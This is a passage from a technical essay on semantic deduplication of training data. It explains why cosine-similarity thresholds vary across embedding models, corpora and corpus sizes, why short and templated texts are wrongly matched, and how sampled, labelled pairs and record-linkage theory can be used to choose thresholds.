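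Abbas and colleagues replaced one CLIP model with another, but they cut the dataset to 40% with each model, so ε could differ between the two. Their test therefore does not show that ε transfers between models. For text, the gap between models may be larger. NVIDIA advises against using embeddings from general language models such as OPT, the family that Abbas and colleagues used for C4, and recommends models trained specifically to embed sentences.

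### The same model on different data

The right threshold can vary even when the embedding model stays the same. *UGMathBench* (2025), a collection of undergraduate maths problems, used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 throughout, but its creators inspected each subject and chose a separate threshold for it:

| Subject | Threshold | Problems before | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.86 | 4,663 | 87% |
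| Combinatorics | 0.89 | 140 | 37% |
| Trigonometry | 0.91 | 399 | 55% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 845 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.92 | 267 | 40% |
| Set theory and logic | 0.96 | 94 | 27% |

The likely reason is that distinct problems in set theory share more symbols and standard phrases than distinct problems in algebra. Using the algebra threshold for set theory would then delete problems that the inspectors wanted to keep. Some of the variation may be noise, though, because 94 problems give few borderline pairs to judge.

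Shared background text has a similar effect. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) collects open research problems, and several problems from one paper often begin with the same long set of definitions. Its creators inspected borderline pairs at several cut-offs and chose 0.90 because a low threshold would have produced many false positives. They compared the original statements and also standalone rewrites, and counted a pair as duplicates if either similarity score exceeded 0.90. Their filtering reduced 20,835 problems to 14,056.

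The right threshold also depends on what the data is for. SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, contained 119 questions about when different Colombian municipalities were founded. Each has its own answer, so learning one doesn't help a model answer the others. But 119 such questions are too many for a test that should cover many subjects. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned version, removed questions with a similarity above 0.77, which cut the set from 3,095 to 2,871. Training data meant to teach a model the founding dates would need a much higher threshold.

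Differences between corpora are often confounded with differences between models. The curves for LAION-440M and C4, for instance, come from different kinds of data and different embedding models. Repeated three-sentence passages had also already been removed from C4, leaving fewer close copies to find.

### Neighbours move closer as a corpus grows

Even with the same source and embedding model, a threshold can stop working when the corpus grows. Each added document could be closer to an existing document than its current nearest neighbour is, so the similarity between a document and its nearest neighbour can only stay the same or rise.

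Kazdan and colleagues measured how fast this happens. They embedded about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, an already deduplicated collection of educational web pages. They drew random samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and calculated the average similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour in the sample.

For comparison, they used an isotropic baseline, which describes embeddings that are spread evenly in all directions. The number of neighbours within a small distance r of a document is then proportional to N × r^d, where N is the number of documents and d the number of dimensions. The nearest neighbour is therefore at a distance proportional to N^(−1/d). The gap, meaning one minus the cosine similarity, is proportional to the square of a small distance, so it shrinks as

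N^(−2/d).

The gap between the average nearest-neighbour similarity and 1 shrinks slowly as the corpus grows when the number of dimensions, d, is large. With 128 dimensions, going from 10,000 documents to 100 million reduces the gap by only 13%. With 20 dimensions, the same growth reduces it by 60%. In that case, an average similarity of 0.60 at 10,000 documents would rise to 0.84 at 100 million, and a threshold of 0.80 that had matched few documents in a pilot would match most documents in the full corpus.

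Kazdan and colleagues fitted curves of this form to the smaller samples. The fit was good up to about a million documents, but above roughly 10 million the gap shrank much faster than the curves predicted. When the embeddings had fewer dimensions, neighbours became close at smaller sample sizes.

The same paper contains a model that suggests why small samples are misleading. Suppose a corpus draws on K equally common meanings. The probability that a document shares its meaning with at least one other is approximately

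1 − e^(−(N − 1)/K).

If K is 50 million, this is 2% for a sample of a million documents and 86% for a sample of 100 million. A document's nearest neighbour is therefore usually just on a related topic in the small sample, but usually has the same meaning in the large one. The true value of K is unknown, and real meanings are not equally common, but the model produces the kind of sharp change that Kazdan and colleagues observed.

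The paper calls these close neighbours "semantic collisions". However, the measurement covers only their similarity under one embedding model, and nobody labelled the pairs as duplicates or non-duplicates. The paper uses other experiments to test how such pairs affect training.

A larger corpus also produces more false matches. Suppose two unrelated documents exceed the threshold only once in a billion comparisons. In a corpus of a million documents, about 0.1% of the unique ones will have a false match that puts them at risk of removal. In a corpus of 100 million, nearly 10% will, even though the threshold is just as reliable for any one pair. A developer who tunes the threshold on a small random sample would barely notice the problem.

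Synthetic text, written by a language model, reaches this point sooner. Kazdan and colleagues repeated the measurement on Recycling-the-Web, a synthetic collection of 44 million documents, and the gap began to shrink faster than predicted at about a tenth of the size. A threshold tested on a million web pages may therefore be a poor guide even for a synthetic corpus of a few million documents.

### Thresholds in published projects

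Projects that use the same embedding model still choose very different thresholds. Four values are in use for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone:

- **0.80:** Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-T2I*, used this value for synthetic prompts for an image generator.
- **0.85:** *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* uses this value to merge short names of business risks.
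- **0.93:** NVIDIA's quick-start example for text sets ε to 0.07.
- **0.99:** NVIDIA's default ε is 0.01.

The first of these had the largest consequences. Ma and colleagues cut 44.8 million prompts to 5.6 million. They chose embeddings over MinHash because many prompts shared a sentence pattern but differed in an important detail. To support the 0.80 cut-off, they mark it on a histogram of similarities in a random subset. The histogram shows how common high scores are, but not whether prompts that score 0.82 ask for the same picture.

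For the semiconductor study, Ema Salkić and colleagues say they chose their threshold "conservatively rather than through a formal sensitivity analysis", and that trying other values would take little computation because they had saved the embeddings. NVIDIA advises users to experiment, and its software can stop after computing the similarities so that users can look at the distribution before they set ε. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give 0.92 for embeddings and 0.85 for MinHash in an example configuration for CuratorKIT, without explaining either choice. The two numbers are not on the same scale, because only the embedding threshold is a cosine similarity.

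Other projects did compare several values. For *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), the researchers clustered patients' questions at several thresholds and checked the clusters by hand. They chose 0.75, at which the clusters seemed neither too narrow nor too broad. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system that splits text into short factual claims, uses 0.92 to detect redundant claims. Its developers chose this value on validation data, then recalculated the share of redundant claims across 8,400 outputs at thresholds from 0.80 to 0.95. At 0.80, a claim about a person's birth date could match one about when that person's reign began.

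| Items | Source | Embedding model | Threshold | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | Abbas and colleagues | CLIP | 0.93 | target size of 63% |
| Image prompts | Ma and colleagues | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.80 | histogram of similarities |
| Names of business risks | Salkić and colleagues | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.85 | judgement, no test |
| General text | NVIDIA | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.99 (default), 0.93 (example) | advice to experiment |
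| Examples for fine-tuning | Bhattacharjee and colleagues | not specified | 0.92 | example setting, unexplained |
| School maths problems | Singh and colleagues | none (word counts) | 0.85 | fixed value |
| Factual test questions | *SimpleQA Verified* | Gemini Embeddings | 0.77 | "works well" |
| Patients' medical questions | *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* | text-embedding-3-large | 0.75 | several values, clusters checked by hand |
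| Research maths problems | *ResearchMath-14K* | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | several values, borderline pairs checked by hand |
| Undergraduate maths problems | *UGMathBench* | text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.86 to 0.96 | manual inspection of each subject |
| Short factual claims | *CREDENCE* | BGE-large | 0.92 | validation data, values from 0.80 to 0.95 compared |

The checks in the last four rows differ in strength. Recalculating a redundancy rate at several thresholds shows how much the rate depends on the threshold, but not which rate is correct. Inspecting borderline pairs comes closer to showing that, although none of these projects reports what share of the inspected pairs were duplicates.

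Spiesberger and colleagues measured the share of duplicates at different similarities, using 128,408 pairs of a training example and a test question. Fewer than 1% of the pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, and above that the share rose almost continuously with similarity. They suggest a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, which is lower than any value in the table.

Part of the difference comes from their broad definition of a duplicate. They also placed the threshold where the share of duplicates rises fastest, and many of the pairs flagged at that point may still be false positives. False positives are acceptable in a search for leaked test questions, where they only require a second look, but in deduplication they can lead to the removal of a document that has no copy.

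## Why short and templated texts are wrongly matched

A similarity threshold works only if true duplicates score higher than pairs of distinct texts. This often fails for short and templated texts, and a very simple model of an embedding can explain why.

### A toy model

Suppose that each word has its own vector of length 1, that the vectors of different words are at right angles, and that a text's embedding is the average of its word vectors. Take two texts of equal length, with no repeated words, that share m words and differ in d words. Each shared word adds 1 to the sum of products, and the differing words add nothing. Before averaging, each text's vector has length √(m + d). The cosine similarity is therefore

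m / (m + d).

Two maths problems with 19 words in common and one different number score 19/20, or 0.95, although their answers differ. The model amounts to comparing word counts, so the flight advertisements get the same scores as before:

| Compared with the Halifax–Basel original | Shared words | Toy similarity | Same offer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Budget" instead of "cheap" | 12 of 13 | 0.92 | yes |
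| Maui to Dubrovnik | 11 of 13 | 0.85 | no |
| Paraphrase | 4 of 13 | 0.32 | yes |

The paraphrase has only 12 words, so its score is 4/√(13 × 12). Any threshold low enough to remove the paraphrase also removes the Maui route.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the general rule that if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, any threshold that accepts the right one also accepts the wrong one. The paper is about semantic caches, which store a chatbot's answers and reuse one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old question's. Research on caches is useful here because the harm from a false match is obvious, since the user gets the answer to a different question.

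### Shared frames and short texts

In the toy model, the score depends only on the share of words that differ. A template raises the score by adding shared words around the part that varies. If two texts differ by one word, they score 0.95 at 20 words long and 0.995 at 200 words long, however much that word matters.

Short texts pose a different problem because they have no further detail to show whether two wordings mean the same thing, so the whole difference in meaning can rest on one word. "Flights to Basel" and "Flights to Dublin" score only 0.67, so a strict threshold would keep both. But "Basel air tickets" scores 0.33 against "Flights to Basel", even though it means much the same. Developers who lower the threshold to catch such rewordings will also match the Basel and Dublin flights.

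*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) compares chat prompts with search queries, which are shorter. At a threshold of 0.80, the cache had an error rate of 11.4% on chat prompts and 34.3% on search queries. At 0.97, the error rates were similar (5.2% and 4.7%), but the cache matched 73% of chat prompts and only 28% of search queries. The paper attributes the difference to short, keyword-heavy queries, which are easier to mistake for one another. The two collections also differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole difference.

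*TweakLLM* (2025) shows that a strict threshold can miss most true matches. On pairs of short questions, one widely used caching system with a threshold of 0.97 found only about 20% of the true matches, though 97% of the matches it made were correct.

*A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* shows the same weakness when it merges short risk labels at a similarity threshold of 0.85. All members belonged to the same subclass of risk or opportunity in only 45% to 52% of the resulting clusters. Some of the disagreement is noise, because the language model that assigned the subclasses was right about 71% of the time, and connected components can also chain unrelated labels together. But a cluster's average similarity correlated only weakly (0.23) with its agreement on subclass. The paper attributes this to embedding only the short labels,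 whereas the classification used the full context.

### Where trained models depart from the toy

Trained embedding models place "cheap" and "budget" close together, and their embeddings also depend on context and word order. The toy model ignores word order, so "flight from Halifax to Basel" and "flight from Basel to Halifax" would have identical embeddings.

Synonyms are easy to add. If each word and its replacement have similarity s instead of 0, the score becomes

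(m + ds) / (m + d).

This raises a paraphrase's score, but only very close synonyms lift it above a templated pair. Suppose a 20-word paraphrase keeps five words and replaces 15. Two problems that differ in one number score 0.95, so the paraphrase scores higher only if (5 + 15s)/20 > 0.95, which requires s > 0.93. If the two numbers also have similar vectors, the templated pair scores above 0.95 and s must be higher still.

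Real models can still rank paraphrases first, as the sentence embeddings did for the school maths problems of Singh and colleagues. How reliably they do this depends on the model and on what has changed between the texts.

#### Negation

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, compared instructions with rewrites that reversed their meaning by changing a word or two, and with faithful rewrites that kept their meaning in new wording. The average token-level Jaccard index with the original was about 0.72 for the reversals and about 0.06 for the faithful rewrites. Frias tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on two tasks. In 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, every reversal scored as more similar to its original than every faithful rewrite did, as the toy model predicts.

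Frias then compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. The two best models gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. These embeddings contain information about negation, but differences in wording usually have a larger effect on the score. The test sets had only ten pairs of each kind per task, and only one person labelled them.

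LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a filter that removes redundant documents at a similarity threshold of 0.95. On 20% to 90% of Frias's pairs, depending on the embedding model, it dropped one document even though the two disagreed. Frias also audited a working system that was meant to notice when a rewrite had changed an instruction. The system missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. It did worst when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed.

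A negation can be even harder to detect in a longer text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence stating that funding "may be available" for certain grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. In the toy model, the negation also scores higher if it adds one word, because the harmless change adds two.

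One likely reason for these wrong matches is how people usually define similarity when they build and test embedding models. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) criticises a standard definition for relying mainly on topic, which a sentence and its negation share.

#### Swapped roles and related words

Michail, Psychias and colleagues tested a wider range of changes in *ALEE* (2026). They took English texts with translations in more than 275 languages and altered the English in one of four ways: negating a statement, swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its opposite, or using a more general word, such as "bird" for "penguin". An embedding model passed if it placed the translation closer to the original than to the altered version. Since the translation is in another language, shared wording does little to bring it closer to either version.

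No model got every case right, and negation was consistently the easiest of the four. In an earlier test in English, *Sentence Smith* (2025), models did worse on negation than on role swaps, failing on 29% and 21% of cases respectively. The two tests used different models and tasks, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold for another model.

Text length had a more consistent effect. Michail and colleagues changed only one sentence in each paragraph and found that accuracy was 15% to 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences. The unchanged sentences act like the fixed text in a template.

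#### Numbers and names

For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), Deng, Duan and colleagues wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. The embedding of "Who owns over 15% of the company?" should be closer to that of "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" than to that of the same sentence with 5%. Across 13 models and 18 number formats, accuracy averaged 54%, while guessing would score 50%. The best single result was 74%, on numbers such as 0.8. The all-MiniLM-L6-v2 model, which several deduplication projects use, scored between 49% and 52.5% on every format.

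This is a harder task than deduplication requires. A model could give 5% and 20% clearly different embeddings without placing the larger one nearer to "over 15%". In a second, more relevant experiment, Deng and colleagues wrote a sentence about a shareholder named John Smith and filled its one slot with each number from 1 to 1,000. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the stronger models in the main test, the similarities between sentences with neighbouring numbers were almost all close to 1. They were lower when the model embedded the numbers alone.

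Embeddings can also wrongly match texts that differ in names or other entities. *KGCache* (2026) matches questions by embedding and checks whether they need information about the same entities. On one set of complex questions, the overlap in entities between matched questions was incomplete at every threshold that produced matches. On a simpler set, it was incomplete at 0.90. Yet answer quality stayed within 1.2 percentage points of a system without a cache, at a threshold of 0.95 for the complex questions and 0.90 for the simpler ones, so not every mismatch did harm.

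### How length shifts the scale

Length also affects the similarity between unrelated texts, which is the baseline for any threshold. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. They then calculated the average similarity between different comments at each length.

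| Embedding model | Average at 10 words | Average at 150 words | Random pairs of full comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.924 |
| BGE-base | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.520 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths, with no steady trend | | 0.111 |

Training for sentence similarity doesn't remove the effect by itself, because BGE and mpnet both have such training and only mpnet is nearly unaffected.

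A small change to the toy model reproduces the rise. Suppose all word vectors point slightly in one common direction, which accounts for a tenth of their squared length. Averaging many words cancels their individual parts but not the common part. Two unrelated texts of n words then have a similarity of

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/n),

which is 0.53 for ten words and 0.94 for 150.

Models like DeBERTa or BGE give unrelated short texts lower similarity scores than unrelated long ones. This is further evidence that shortness does not cause false matches by inflating similarity. Short texts are wrongly matched because one word can decide their meaning. For long texts, the high baseline similarity is an additional source of false matches.

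*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) concludes instead that length has little effect on cosine similarity. Across 4,410 examples, no single number in its embeddings correlated strongly enough with length to change the similarity much. Many weak correlations could still add up, but the conclusion may also be right for that embedding model, just as length hardly matters for mpnet.

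### Templates in real training data

The C4 placeholder pages from Abbas and colleagues are short texts that share a frame and differ only in a person's name. In the toy model, two such pages score about 0.9 on their first 19 words alone, and any further shared text raises the score. The formula doesn't strictly apply to SemDeDup, which used the embedding of the last token rather than an average. But the name comes early and the text after it is the same, so the final embeddings are probably very similar.

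Li, Zhou and colleagues found much larger clusters when they built *CuraWeb* (2026), a collection of English web pages. These included calculators for the tax rates of different places, salary calculators for each US state, and reference sheets for colour codes. Some clusters contained hundreds of thousands of pages, and up to 99.96% of the pages in a cluster were duplicates by the researchers' measure.

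MinHash had not removed these pages, even though they share a frame. This makes sense if the slots are spread through the text. Suppose every fifth word is a number that changes from page to page. Then every five-word sequence contains a changed number, so two pages have no such sequence in common and their Jaccard index is 0. Their toy similarity is still 0.80, and it rises to 0.96 if the numbers have a similarity of 0.8 to one another.

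Embeddings are therefore good at finding this kind of page, but they may also remove material that isn't templated. Li and colleagues note that technical documents tend to fall near the threshold because they use the same specialised terms. Semantic deduplication, which followed MinHash, cut their collection from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion, and the share of science and technical documents fell from 25.1% to 19.5%. These figures imply that the step removed about 37% of the technical documents and 13% of the rest, even though the team tried to protect technical text by requiring evidence from several matches before deleting a page. Technical pages may simply contain more repetition, and the published shares aren't enough to separate that from false matches.

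The choice of embedding model can make false matches between templated texts more likely. One of the four models that Li and colleagues tested, jina-v3, had a strong prefix bias, so texts with the same opening tended to get similarity scores that were too high. Texts built from a template with a long fixed introduction would be especially likely to be wrongly matched.

### When the match is an error

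Whether a match between two texts built from the same template is a false positive depends on what information the differing words add. A language model learns almost nothing more from a thousand placeholder pages with different names than from one, because the pages contain no information about the people named.

It is less clear whether the tax calculator pages should count as duplicates. Li and colleagues call such pages "semantically equivalent", which is nearly true for learning how English works. But if each page lists the tax rates of one place, keeping only one page loses the rates for all the others. Facts would be lost in the same way from the flight advertisements and the founding dates of Colombian towns.

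In arithmetic problems, the numbers determine the answer. Two problems about buying apples may call for the same method, so someone who only wants to cover many methods could drop one. If the aim is to give a model practice in calculation, or to stop it from memorising one answer for a familiar wording, the variants with different numbers are the useful part of the data.

Examples for safety training can depend on the slot even more. "How do I get rid of a wasp?" and "How do I get rid of a witness?" share seven of their eight words and score 0.875 in the toy model, but a model should answer the first and refuse the second. Deleting either also removes the contrast between them, and a model trained on what remains could learn to respond to the frame instead of the word in the slot.

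### Do embeddings protect templated prompts?

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, chose embeddings with a threshold of 0.80 because MinHash can delete image prompts that share a sentence pattern but ask for different things.

Their criticism of MinHash is fair in principle, but the toy model doesn't support the remedy, because at the same numerical threshold the embedding rule removes more templated prompts than MinHash does. Take two 20-word prompts that differ in one word near the middle. They share 15 of 21 distinct three-word sequences, a Jaccard index of 0.71, so MinHash with a cut-off of 0.80 keeps both. Their toy embedding similarity is 0.95, so the embedding rule deletes one. With three changed words spread through the prompt, the Jaccard index falls to 0.33, while the toy similarity is still 0.85.

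Ma and colleagues could still be right about some prompts. A trained model may give the subject of a picture much more weight than the words around it, so prompts for a cat and a lighthouse would get very different embeddings even if the rest of the wording were identical. A change from three candles to four is less likely to have this effect, especially since they used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model that did no better than guessing on numbers. In describing the deduplication step, they don't compare the two methods on the same prompts, so they don't show which one kept more of the distinct prompts.

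CuraWeb also suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues added embeddings because MinHash let too many templated pages through. Both teams can be right about their own data if the words that fill the template's slots matter more in image prompts than on calculator pages. But we would need another reason to expect a method that is good at removing templated text to also be good at preserving it.

### Changing what is compared

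A program could delete the frame, meaning the words that nearly all members of a cluster share, and embed what is left. In the toy model, the similarity of two maths problems with different numbers then falls from 0.95 to 0. Experiments by Deng and colleagues offer some support, since most models did better on their number questions after the researchers removed the financial context. But placeholder pages with different names would also look entirely different, so all of them would stay in the data. The method therefore suits data whose slots are known to matter.

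A variant that needs less computation is centring, which subtracts the average embedding of the whole collection from every embedding. This removes what all the texts share, but not the frame of any one template. It also has side effects. After centring, Liu and Shu found average DeBERTa similarities of 0.34 at ten words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150.

After embeddings propose a pair, a second check can compare the slots separately and reject the match if the numbers, names or negations differ. This check would keep the Maui advertisement and both versions of the instruction about the study drug. When training examples come with answers, comparing the answers can also catch false matches, and would separate the wasp example from the witness example. But strict checks can also reject true duplicates. The paraphrase of the flight advertisement says "by 30 June" where the original says "before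 the end of June", so a check for matching numbers would reject that pair. The check would also need to recognise that 8% and 0.08 are the same.

**Thresholds can vary by length or source.** *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends different thresholds for different types of content, and *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) describes proposals to adapt the threshold to each prompt. Liu and Shu got better results by comparing only texts in the same length band, using five bands with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words. With this method, an apparent trend in their Reddit data disappeared under all three embedding models, because it had come mostly from changing comment lengths. These adjustments correct for different baselines, but they can't help when a wrong match outranks a right one within the same band, as the Maui advertisement outranks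 the paraphrase.

A deduplication filter can require two texts to score high on both word overlap and embedding similarity before it deletes one. This protects technical documents that use the same terms in different sentences. It does little for templated texts, which score high on both measures, and it misses paraphrases, which have few words in common.

A more flexible version learns how to combine the two scores, so that high word overlap can count against a match. Frias tried this and reached a balanced accuracy of 75% on the data used to fit the rule, where guessing gives 50%. It fell to 53% on separately written examples. Faithful rewrites had a Jaccard index with the original of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set but 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so the rule had learned the writing habits of the first set. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did no better on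 the new examples.

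## Choosing a threshold by checking sampled pairs

A threshold that brings a dataset to its target size can still delete the wrong texts. Developers can estimate how often this happens by labelling a sample of matched pairs, then use the results to set the threshold.

### The procedure

1. Define "duplicate" for the purpose at hand. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, counted two newspaper articles as duplicates if both came from the same original article, however heavily an editor had cut one of them. Different articles that shared a quotation did not count, and neither did an article and its update with later news. Flight advertisements need a similar rule about whether a new route makes a new text.
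2. Run the similarity step without deleting anything. Save each matched pair, its score, and which of the two texts the algorithm would delete.
3. Sort the pairs into narrow bands of similarity. Within each band, separate short texts from long ones and templated texts from the rest, then draw the same number of pairs from each group.
4. Label the pairs in random order with the scores hidden. Someone who sees "0.99" beside a pair may look for reasons to call it a duplicate.
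5. Estimate the false-positive share, which is the fraction of flagged pairs that are not duplicates, for each band and group.
6. Set the cut by comparing the harm from wrong deletions with the harm from duplicates left in the data.
7. Label a fresh sample at the chosen cut. The cut that looked best on the first sample probably owes part of its result to luck.

Step 3 is necessary because duplicates are rare among all possible pairs. The test set of Silcock and colleagues contains 54,996 duplicate pairs and about 100.9 million other pairs, or roughly one duplicate in 1,800. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would probably contain no duplicates. Sampling only from pairs above the threshold helps, but it may still leave few pairs near the threshold, where the decision is hardest. The sample should also include some pairs below the lowest threshold under consideration, to show which duplicates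 the method would miss.

Five bands, four groups and 50 pairs from each combination make 1,000 labels, or about 17 hours of work at a minute per pair.

When developers combine equal-sized samples from different similarity bands, they need to weight each band's false-positive rate by the number of pairs in the band. Suppose 90,000 pairs score above 0.95 and 2% of them are false positives, while 10,000 pairs score between 0.90 and 0.95 and 60% are false positives. The simple average of the two rates is 31%, but only 7.8% of all 100,000 pairs are false positives. Developers should still judge each band separately, because 7.8% might look acceptable even though 60% of the pairs added by lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 are false positives.

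### How much a small sample can show

If 8 of 50 sampled pairs are false positives, the estimated share is 16%. The true share could be quite different. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true share in about 95% of repeated samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p is 0.16, n is 50 and z is 1.96, so the interval is (0.198 ± 0.109)/1.077, or about 8% to 29%. With 32 errors in 200 pairs, the estimate is still 16%, but the interval narrows to about 12% to 22%. Halving the width takes about four times as many labelled pairs.

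If 100 sampled pairs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 100 correct pairs in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. If deletions had the same error rate, a project that deleted 100 million documents could wrongly lose three million of them.

Silcock and colleagues trained an embedding model on old newspapers, then applied it with unchanged settings to modern news and to patents. From each collection, they checked 50 groups of supposed duplicates that a hashing method had missed. In the news sample, 20% of the groups were false positives, many of them updated stories, compared with 4% in the patent sample. The 95% intervals are 11% to 33% for news and 1% to 13% for patents, so the news matches were probably less reliable, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

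These intervals assume that each pair is an independent draw. Fifty pairs from one family of templated pages provide much less information than fifty unrelated pairs, because a single judgement about the template determines most of their labels.

### Pairs, clusters and deletions

A group of n texts that all match one another contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*, give the example of 10 records that form 45 pairs. Their subject is record linkage, the task of finding database records that refer to the same person or thing. The imbalance is far greater in web data:

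| | One group of 1,000 texts | 1,000 separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| Texts deleted | 999 | 1,000 |

A random sample of 100 matched pairs from this corpus has an 82% chance of coming entirely from the large group. If the large group contains true copies and all the separate pairs are false matches, only 0.2% of matched pairs are wrong, but 50% of the deleted texts should have been kept. If instead the large group contains 1,000 distinct pages from one template and the separate pairs are true duplicates, nearly every matched pair is wrong, but half of the deletions are correct.

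The error per deletion matters more because deletions change the training data. One can estimate it by drawing deleted texts at random and comparing each with the most similar surviving text. This also reveals chain removal, in which the algorithm deletes a text and then its only duplicate. A large group will still supply many of the sampled deletions, so it helps to limit the number drawn from any one group and weight the results to correct for that limit.

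Very large groups are worth checking separately. Silcock and colleagues set aside 27 groups of more than 1,000 news articles each. These tended to be templated medical reports, crime reports and obituaries, where the details filled into the template may carry all the information that matters.

Another mistake is to check matches only within a small labelled dataset. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) demonstrates this with 10,000 synthetic records of names and birth dates, and an algorithm whose matches were right only 52% of the time. In each of 5,000 trials, the researchers sampled 200 records, added all their true duplicates, and measured the share of matches among these records that were right. In more than half the trials, it was 100%. Most wrong matches joined a sampled record to one outside the sample, so the check missed them. A sound check must include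 every match of a sampled text, wherever the other text is in the corpus.

### Weighing the two errors

Let a be the cost of wrongly deleting a distinct text, b the cost of leaving a duplicate in the data, and f the false-positive share in a band. Acting on a match in that band has an expected cost of f × a, and ignoring it has an expected cost of (1 − f) × b. Deletion is therefore the better choice when

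f < b / (a + b).

If deleting a distinct text is as bad as keeping a duplicate, deletion makes sense in any similarity band where fewer than half of the matches are wrong. If it is nine times as bad, the limit falls to 10%.

Developers can only roughly judge how much harm each error does, and the harm can differ within one corpus. Wrongly deleting a placeholder page does almost none. Deleting the question about getting rid of a witness, because it resembles one about a wasp, could remove the only example that teaches a model to refuse it. Developers can therefore use a stricter threshold for safety examples than for shop pages, even if both groups have the same share of false positives at every score.

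The calculation treats each match as one deletion. When large groups are common, f should be the error per deleted text.

### Two thresholds with human review between them

A single threshold forces a decision on every pair. Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, allow three decisions: link, non-link and possible link. A pair is a possible link when the evidence is too weak to decide at the error rates the user will accept, so a person reviews it.

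Fellegi and Sunter's method starts with a list of agreements and disagreements between two records, such as "same surname, different street". Let m be the probability of seeing that list if the records refer to the same person, and u the probability if they don't. The ratio m/u measures how strongly the list suggests a match. For example, if surnames agree in 95% of true matches and 0.1% of other pairs, agreement on surname has a ratio of 950. The method links pairs whose ratio is above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any two achievable error rates, no other method leaves fewer pairs for review.

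If the comparisons are independent, their ratios can be multiplied. A shared rare surname is stronger evidence of a match than a shared common one, because it is less likely to occur by chance. The same principle would help with templated texts, since a template that appears on thousands of pages is weak evidence that any two of them are duplicates. Cosine similarity doesn't explicitly adjust for how common a shared feature is.

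For semantic deduplication, a developer might delete duplicates automatically above a similarity of 0.97, keep everything below 0.90, and review the pairs in between. Binette and colleagues describe a similar process at Statistics Canada, where clerks inspect pairs sampled from different levels of linkage weight, a score based on this theory. At web scale, people can't review the whole middle range. Ten million pairs would take about 167,000 hours at a minute each, so the review would need a language model or an automatic comparison of names and numbers.

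Fellegi and Sunter limit the fraction of all non-matching pairs that the rule links by mistake, which differs from the false-positive share, the fraction of links that are wrong. A limit of 0.1% would allow about 101,000 wrong links among the 100.9 million non-duplicate pairs in the newspaper test set. With that many errors, nearly two thirds of the rule's links would be wrong even if it found all 54,996 true duplicates.

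### CuraWeb's labelled bands

Li and colleagues used band sampling to choose among four embedding models for CuraWeb. They took pairs with similarities from 0.90 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label them. With jina-v3, more than 40% of the matches at high similarity were false positives. The team chose EmbeddingGemma-300m, which separated duplicates from other pairs better than jina-v3 and two versions of Qwen3.

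Even the chosen model made many false matches. The table shows its false-positive shares, first when a single match is enough to delete a document, then with a voting rule that the team designed:

| Similarity | Points per match | False positives, single match | False positives, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
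| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

With a single match, the threshold should be 0.96 if a wrong deletion is as bad as a missed duplicate, because more than half of the matches in the next band down are wrong. If a wrong deletion is twice as bad as a missed duplicate, a band qualifies only if at most one third of its matches are wrong, and none does. If a missed duplicate is three times as bad as a wrong deletion, the threshold drops to 0.92.

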